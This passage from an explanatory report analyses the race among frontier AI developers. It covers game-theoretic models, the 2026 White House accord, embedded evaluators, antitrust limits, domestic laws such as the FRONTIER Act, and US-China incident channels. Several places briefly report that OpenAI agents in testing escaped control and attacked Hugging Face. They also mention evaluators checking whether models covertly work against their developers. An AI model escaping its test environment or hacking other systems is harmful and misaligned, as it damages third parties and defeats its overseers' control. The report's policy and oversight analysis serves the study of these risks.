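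This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams take more risk when they know that a rival is close. But those teams choose only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint later. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, so information also gives them a reason to keep their promises.

Which effect is stronger in practice probably depends on how much time companies have to react. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. If one company could win for good within a few months, its rivals' threat to race later would do little to deter it, and the older model would be the better guide.

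The assumption that a hidden model is harmless until its release is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026, when OpenAI agents that were still in testing attacked Hugging Face. If unreleased models are dangerous, a company that cheats in secret endangers itself sooner, which may discourage it from cheating, but it also endangers everyone else before they know about it.

### One careful company

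Gan calculates what happens if one of three companies slows down and the other two choose their own best response. If all three race, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Research share of the careful company | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
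| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a company that almost stops its research achieves only 27% of the reduction that a rule at the same level would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat, but this depends on the size of the prize compared with the rest of a company's business. If the prize were smaller, they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

Gan concludes that companies would break a voluntary pledge to limit their speed, because each would still gain by speeding up from the pace that is best for the industry as a whole.

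That conclusion is bleaker than Fudenberg and Koh's mostly because each company in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Companies cannot agree to slow down only if others do, or punish a rival that cheats. Gan acknowledges that allowing strategies to change over time could alter the result. The table is therefore a good guide to what unconditional restraint achieves, but it can't rule out that a conditional agreement would work between companies that can monitor each other.

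### What the companies tried

In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The signatories asked for the means to slow down more than for an immediate slowdown.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes it. The news agency ANI reported in September that Amodei proposed three steps:

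- Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them.
- The industry would coordinate how fast it advances.
- Countries would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which a company can do without anyone else's consent. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day. Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's model, this was a sensible place to begin, because evaluators who track unreleased models and publish what they find would shorten the time in which a company could cheat undetected and make a later agreement on speed easier to keep.

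The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
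- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says that turning these measures into law may make sense over time. It also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while checking quite different things.

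Several important companies are missing from the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. No Chinese developer signed either.

In July 2023, Microsoft, Amazon and five other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safe and trustworthy AI. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found that companies were doing more to test their models for flaws and to watermark AI-generated content, but found no meaningful improvement in transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies, could not tell whether they would have taken these measures without the commitments.

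The same doubt will apply to the Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed it, so the new part for them may be the board committee. Companies that had made no such promise took on more.

### Audits without a speed limit

Gan uses the model of company racing to predict that the Accord will not slow the race, because every company can still choose how much compute to put into capability research and a head start is worth as much as before.

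Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. In Gan's main calculation, each company uses 5% of its compute for safety. If all three used 25% instead, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%.

Safer development makes speed less risky, so companies speed up, which cancels part of the benefit. When safety spending rises to 25%, racing companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%. They also speed up if audits make safety research a quarter more productive. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at an unchanged pace.

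Gan is probably right about the direction of this effect but may overstate its size. A company that puts 25% of its compute into safety and 75% into research has none left to serve customers. This does not hurt the company in the model, which does not count revenue from customers during the race. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon run out of money, so it could not speed up nearly as much.

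The fall from 75% to 54% is also large compared with Gan's other results, and slightly larger than the fall one company achieves by almost halting its research on its own. But the Accord doesn't require companies to spend any particular amount on safety, let alone five times as much, and Gan doesn't try to measure how well the Accord's audits will work.

The Accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. An auditor's private report to the board may help the company find a dangerous fault, but rivals learn nothing from it about how fast the company is moving. Such a report therefore does little to support the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

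### What they had done by December

More than two months after the signing, much of the Accord was still only planned. On 3 December the government's AI task force met the six signatories and set dates. According to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

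The companies had made more progress on their evaluator pledges. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

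Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looks more independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. They won't see user data, legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can ask for redactions in categories the two agreed on beforehand.

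OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, shows in detail that the agreements are narrower than Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

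None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and they have no access to its internal Slack messages. Apollo may report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

In October, the month before these agreements, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. All three have since called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support them on access.

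Even good access has limits, because the science of testing AI is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to infer much from test results about how a model will behave outside the test. It should be easier to measure how fast a company is improving its models, which is what the parties to a pacing agreement would need to know.

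METR's report of 5 November is an early attempt to measure a company's pace. Using about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with employees, it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Midway through those weeks, Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic had not promised to keep to any particular speed, so it broke no agreement. But the finding shows that a call for restraint reveals little about a company's actual pace.

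Anthropic removed a good deal from the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. To agree on pace, rivals need to know how fast a company is moving but not how it does so, and evaluators could in principle publish the speed and keep the methods secret. In this case, however, the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

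### Does competition law allow it?

Companies that agree to compete less usually break the law. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge many others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Agreements on safety standards have a fair chance of being found lawful under the rule of reason. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that applies the rule to qualifying research ventures and standards development, but notes that the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Competitors who meet to discuss safety controls could easily move on to release dates or prices.

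An agreement to slow down research is legally much riskier. Companies could argue that it prevents a catastrophe, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The court held that an association can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies would be making a similar argument about the AI race, although the engineers' rule concerned prices and no court has applied the decision to an agreement on AI research.

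Regulators have also punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A regulator might treat AI companies differently, because they would be slowing down a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it. But companies that relied on this distinction would be taking a large legal risk.

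Gan sees a case for treating agreements to limit research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless, since the model leaves out what customers would lose.

Companies might avoid the antitrust problem by slowing down without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's strategy requires only that each company watch the other and respond, and US law doesn't generally forbid companies to act alike if each decides for itself. They would still need a shared idea of the right speed, which is hard to reach without talking. US law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for a rule that would bind them all.

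### Would it protect the companies in front?

Critics suspect that leading companies want a slowdown to keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a financial interest.

The suspicion is reasonable given who attends the meetings. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met the government at the White House to discuss how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that they couldn't see the rules. Large companies can also afford auditors and board committees more easily than small ones. The Accord doesn't require anyone to pay for them,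 but a law based on it might.

If a slowdown would be profitable for the companies that propose it, that proves little about their motives. In the earlier example, at a hazard of 0.15, both companies are worth more if they pace than if they race, and the agreement would collapse if they weren't. A sincere agreement could therefore look as good to shareholders as a self-serving one.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the follower advances at full speed until the two are level, so the leader gives up its advantage. A rule that slows every company by the same amount, as in Gan's model, keeps them in their current order. Existing leaders would therefore have good reason to prefer the equal slowdown, and newcomers to object to it.

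Letting others catch up also leaves more companies at the frontier, which in most of the models makes a race more dangerous if the agreement later breaks down.

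## What can domestic law do about the race?

Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law can bind companies that don't trust one another. Some laws change how a company behaves while it races, for instance by requiring it to test its models. Others change what it gains by going faster, or limit how fast it can go. The laws in force in December 2026 are mostly of the first kind.

### What the laws in force require

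The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. It defines these models by capability and presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

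These duties affect the race a little, because every developer that sells in the EU has to do the testing, which puts a careful company at less of a disadvantage. But the Act assesses models one by one. Suppose two companies run the required tests, and each then starts training its next model three months early for fear of the other. Both may be complying with the law, although the race has become more dangerous. The Act has no instrument aimed at competition between developers, such as a power for the Commission to set a common pace or limit what companies spend on getting ahead. The code of practice also largely leaves each company to define how much risk is acceptable.

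American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Other Californian laws that took effect that month, on companion chatbots and training data disclosure, have even less to do with the speed of AI development. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publishing and reporting duties.

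Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes it and the California and New York laws as "closely related". The summary explains a federal bill that would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If these areas reflect what the state laws cover, none of those laws limits how quickly a company may develop its next model.

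### The federal gap

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The administration has tried to override state laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, but none of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

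| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Give a licensed verifier continuous access |

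Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on a version of the bill that would leave stricter state laws in place. This version would also require companies to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people) and submit it to audits. That requirement addresses the race more directly than anything in the state laws, because automated research is one way a small lead could become a large one.

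A new Congress meets in January, so the bill's sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they will fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump has repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate.

### Five times as much safety work

Laws of this kind try to improve safety at whatever speed companies choose. Gan's model of three racing companies gives an idea of how far that could go. Gan requires all three to spend a fixed share of their compute on safety and leaves them free to decide how much to spend on capability research:

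| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on research if they race | Chance of catastrophe if they race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk by 21 percentage points when companies race, but by less than two when a common rule sets their speed. The difference between 53.6% and 4.1% therefore comes almost entirely from speed.

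This depends heavily on how safety research works in the model. At the normal safety share, half of what companies learn about safety comes with time and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times the safety compute makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. The companies also race harder, which by Gan's formulas shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16. They end it with roughly 1.4 times the safety knowledge they would otherwise have had. Under the common rule with only 5% for safety, the period lasts 69 months and they end it with 3.8 times the same baseline.

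Gan also assumes that safety research doesn't speed up as the companies' total compute grows, although that compute doubles every six months. If more chips did speed it up, both a safety quota and waiting might achieve more than the table suggests.

The 4.1% also requires a rule with no deadline. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the risk at the normal safety share would still be 47%, only slightly better than the 53.6% from the safety quota alone. For someone who doubts that a government could hold companies back for more than four years, these are the two figures to compare, and laws about conduct then look much more useful.

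### Making developers pay

Liability changes a company's incentive to race by making it count harm it would otherwise ignore. In Gan's model, each racing company counts a third of the harm to the industry, so it accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3%.

If the law made each company count half the harm, the threshold would fall to 5.5% by the same reasoning. The risk would then be somewhat higher than the 53% chance of catastrophe the model gives for two racing companies, whose threshold is 5.0%. Fairly weak liability could therefore achieve nearly as much as quintupling safety work. If each company counted all the harm, the threshold would be 2.75% and the risk 33%. Courts could in principle go further, since Gan leaves out the public's losses.

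Since no company could pay for all the damage of a catastrophe, liability would have to work through smaller incidents. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, both listed in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring, would take roughly this approach by letting people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking.

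A developer that had to pay for the damage from an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have good reason to secure its tests. Such liability would also protect against larger disasters if the same carelessness causes both, but it would do less about a danger that isn't preceded by smaller accidents.

### Permission to proceed

A government could instead require a company to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its model is safe enough, before it may continue. Companies could then end up competing partly to be first with a convincing safety case, and rivals couldn't overtake them by skipping that work.

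The AI Futures Project imagines a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. It estimates that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan uses the 40% as an input, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would have the same effect. Gan's model therefore can't be used to test whether safety cases would work.

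The FRONTIER Act has some features of such a system, but no fixed cap. According to the summary from Trahan's office, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days provisionally and up to 90 days after a written finding. The company could ask for a hearing and go to court. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

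An order of this kind would give a company a strong reason to avoid the most obvious dangers. But it would do little to slow the race if it stopped only one developer, because the others could use the time to get ahead. In Gan's model, restraint by one company achieves less than a third as much as the same rule applied to every company.

Limiting each company's risk separately can also leave the public facing a large total risk. If a government allowed each of three companies a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 27%. To keep the total at 10%, the government would have to limit each company to about 3.5%, and lower that limit whenever a new competitor arrived.

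The verifiers might also be too lenient because the companies choose them. The bill would forbid verifiers from misrepresenting their findings and require a congressional watchdog to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

Licensing is also the strongest ground for critics' fear that regulation will protect established companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue. Keith reports a related warning from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. But his examples included age-verification laws and differing definitions of AI products. A small company that builds an application on someone else's model would not normally be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, and only the very largest developers would need a verifier.

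The objection is stronger for a challenger about to cross a threshold. A company that reaches $1 billion of AI spending would have to pay for annual audits just when it was trying to catch up. Lawmakers could raise the thresholds to help it, and the bill would let officials do so. But if training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need less compute and money, and high thresholds would not cover it.

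Even if regulation did protect incumbents, it wouldn't necessarily make the race more dangerous, since in most models of racing companies, companies take less risk when they have fewer competitors. Higher prices and fewer new ideas would be serious harms, but the argument about the AI race is concerned with danger.

### Limits on speed and compute

A government could also limit speed directly, for example by capping the share of compute that companies spend on capability research. In Gan's model, the cap would have to be severe to reduce the risk much. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period by only four months, from 18 to 22, because the companies' total compute keeps growing and extra research compute brings diminishing returns. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. A 10% cap extends the period to about 28 months and lowers the risk to 52%, roughly what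 the 25% safety quota achieves.

Such a cap would be difficult to enforce. An experiment that makes a model more reliable may count as safety research, capability research or customer service, and companies would have an incentive to choose whichever label the cap didn't cover. The number of operations in a training run is easier to count, and the EU and the FRONTIER Act already use it as a threshold. But better algorithms let companies do more with the same number of operations, so the authorities would have to keep lowering the limit.

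Some members of Congress want to go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, Rep. Ro Khanna plans a bill prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Unlike audits, these bills would restrain the race directly, because a company that complied would know that its American competitors faced the same restrictions. They would also delay any benefits from the models, and their supporters would have to decide what would be enough to end the pause.

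A law tied to a country's market would still bind developers who moved abroad to avoid it. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a company that moved abroad would still have to comply if it wanted American customers.

However, the law could not reach a developer that could do without those customers or that worked for a foreign government. The existing laws are also a poor test of how many developers would leave, because publishing a safety framework is a much smaller burden than giving up most of one's research.

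### Rewards or punishments?

Governments could subsidize safety work instead of requiring it. In Gan's model, companies would again use part of the improvement to go faster. If subsidies made safety research twice as productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 32% at an unchanged pace. But the companies would put all the compute they could into capability research, so the risk would fall only to 44%, a loss of a bit more than a quarter of the gain. The remaining benefit is still large, and a subsidy needs no agreement among rivals, but doubling the productivity of a whole field of research would be hard to do with public money.

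Governments could also use subsidies to reward careful companies. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in a race between two teams. Careless teams develop AI faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Over time, teams copy more successful teams' strategies.

Suppose careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that other earnings hardly matter:

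1. Two careful teams can each expect half the prize.
2. Two careless teams finish sooner, so each earns 1.5 times as much for the time spent, but only if there is no disaster. Care is better for both if the chance of disaster is above 33%.
3. A careless team always beats a careful one, so carelessness can spread even when it makes everyone worse off. Care spreads by itself only if the chance of disaster is above 78%.

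Between 33% and 78%, the teams face a collective action problem. Han and colleagues let careful teams respond in one of two ways, both of which reduce their own speed. They can slow down a careless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or they can speed up a careful rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff.

Punishment usually works better than reward in this range. It can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the rival, and if it stops the rival completely, careful behaviour can prevail throughout the range. A reward has to speed up its recipient more than it slows the giver. Teams that give rewards also do worse than careful teams that only receive them, so few keep giving, although those that do help careful behaviour spread. Rewards work better than punishment only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient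 much more.

Below 33%, the teams do better by being fast and careless. Strong punishment that puts little burden on whoever imposes it can still suppress carelessness there, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this drawback. The researchers conclude that punishments suit technologies known to be very risky, such as new aircraft, and that rewards are safer when the level of risk is unclear.

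This supports the objection that strict rules can stifle harmless innovation, but "safer" here means safer for innovation. If the risk turned out to be in the middle range, a government that had relied on rewards would usually end up with more careless development than one that had punished carelessness. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

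The disaster in this model also hurts only the careless team. If a catastrophe killed outsiders, carelessness would be worth avoiding at a much lower probability of disaster than 33%. Competitors in the model also have to give up speed to reward or punish each other, whereas a regulator would not. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a weaker reason to prefer rewards for frontier AI than for an ordinary product.

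Han and colleagues also find that their results hardly change if careless teams are sometimes caught and lose what they earned in that round, because speed matters more than current income when the prize is large and close. This suggests that fines may be a weak deterrent. For most violations, the FRONTIER Act would set a maximum fine of $1 million a day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. A very large developer, which under the bill spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, might treat that as a cost of staying ahead. The fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would be harder to dismiss.

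### Making first place worth less

Competition authorities could let companies agree on a common pace, but the agreement might not last without enforcement. They might do better by reducing the advantage of being first. In the main version of Gan's model, a company with a one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If each month of lead counted half as much, that chance would be 44%. The companies would then cut their research from 50% of compute to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. This is a larger reduction than under the 25% safety quota, and it would not require anyone to inspect a company's research.

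Gan notes that an early lead matters less when customers can switch to a later model. A government could make switching easier by requiring companies to let customers take their data and custom settings with them, or by avoiding long contracts with a single supplier. In Gan's model, a smaller prize has a similar effect, so a tax on the leader's exceptional profits might also slow the race, though it could discourage useful investment.

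These measures would help newcomers and customers, so they would suit people who distrust both the leading companies and heavy regulation. But they would do little about companies that race because they expect the first superintelligence to bring lasting power, which no rule on switching would take away. The measures may also achieve less than Gan's figures suggest. Arbel and Tokson think customers already switch easily between models, and the companies are still racing.

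## What could the United States and China agree on?

A domestic law can't reach a developer that works for a foreign government, and no Chinese developer signed the White House Accord. A rule covering all frontier developers would therefore require at least the United States and China to agree. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what it may build.

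### From Washington to Shenzhen

The current talks date from May 2026, when China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. Both worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

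The summit that followed produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments announced this in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The talks are named the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term doesn't imply that the talks cover only systems far more capable than people. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but it doesn't appear in China's text. The American version schedules the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese version "in" November.

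It is unclear what the channel is for. The White House did not specify which agencies would run it or which incidents would require its use (Arab 48, 2026). Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

Neither leader proposed slowing AI down. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. This is only Trump's account of China's position. Xi said the two countries should develop AI for good and keep it under human control, which doesn't rule out a slowdown or endorse one. But Trump may well be right about China, since its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

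In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It isn't clear whether the exchange planned for that month took place. Bessent described an existing dialogue and what he hoped it would do, but didn't mention a particular session. A US-China Political Dialogue met in Beijing on 12 November, but News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes a general meeting of party representatives, businesspeople and scholars. The two governments may count the leaders' own conversation about AI a week later as the planned exchange.

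That conversation took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

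Bessent also gave two versions of the understanding. The second, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chooses and kills a target by itself would break the first version, but perhaps not the second if an officer had ordered the operation. Neither version defines how much a person must do to be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

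KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). In Shenzhen he had rejected "globalist regulation", perhaps simply because he prefers a deal between two countries to a global body. But his government was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, so any guardrail on weapons would have to allow it.

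### What a hotline can do

An essay on the security website War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the September agreement isn't arms control. The agreement sets no limits and provides no verification, which means checking that a party keeps to an accepted limit rather than trusting it to. The essay treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps by which rivals tell each other more to avoid a war neither wants.

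The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries added permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, though such a channel can't make the other side heed a warning.

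Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In the Vienna Document of 2011, European and North American states agreed to share information about their armed forces, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop. According to War on the Rocks, even a withdrawal like this has some value, because a state that departs from an agreed routine gives others an early warning.

The essay reports that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly led to war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. An incident channel could help in such a case. It could also help if AI agents escaped from a test at an American company, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese electricity company:

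1. Chinese officials trace the attack to an American data centre and suspect the US government.
2. Washington explains through the channel that a company has lost control of its agents, and identifies the computers involved.
3. The company shuts the agents down, and Chinese officials see whether the attack stops.
4. If it does, Beijing has less reason to retaliate.

A government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation and then call off the attack. The explanation would be more convincing if the company also handed over records of what its agents had done. Washington can only warn Beijing about incidents it knows of, so the channel depends on laws that require companies to report them.

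None of this slows the race. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead". But a war begun by mistake is one way the race could end in catastrophe, and a hotline may reduce that danger even if both countries keep building AI as fast as they can.

### What a stronger agreement would have to check

War on the Rocks gives several reasons why arms control for AI is difficult. The same technology has civilian and military uses, and cheating is hard to detect. States are also reluctant to reveal what they can do, or to accept limits on a technology whose military value is so uncertain. These problems matter more for some arrangements than for others.

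| Arrangement | What each side must observe | Likely sign of cheating | Likely response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Which models the other tests, and how | A model does something its test report ruled out | Stop accepting the other's results |
| Limits on training | Large groups of chips and what they compute | Missing chips, unexplained power use, gaps in records | Demand an inspection, then drop one's own limit |
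| Threatened sabotage | How close a rival is to a decisive system | Evidence from spies or satellites of a hidden project | Cyberattack, and perhaps a physical strike |
| A joint project | All frontier work outside the project | The same as for limits on training, plus researchers who drop out of sight | Leave the project and race |
| A ban on superintelligence | Chips, and research into better methods | Hidden chips, or unexplained jumps in capability | Sanctions, and in the extreme case force |

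Each government would also have to control its own companies. Chatham House points out that companies, more than states, increasingly control access to the most advanced models and computing power.

### Common tests

The least ambitious of these arrangements would build on Bessent's speech. The two governments would agree on which dangers developers must test for before releasing a model and how to report the results. Neither country would have to slow down for longer than the tests took.

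Common tests could still affect the race by changing what the two governments believe. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, two states could agree to pause only if both thought disaster was likely enough. If officials in both countries watched the same tests fail, their estimates of the risk might move closer together, but they might also both conclude that the danger was small.

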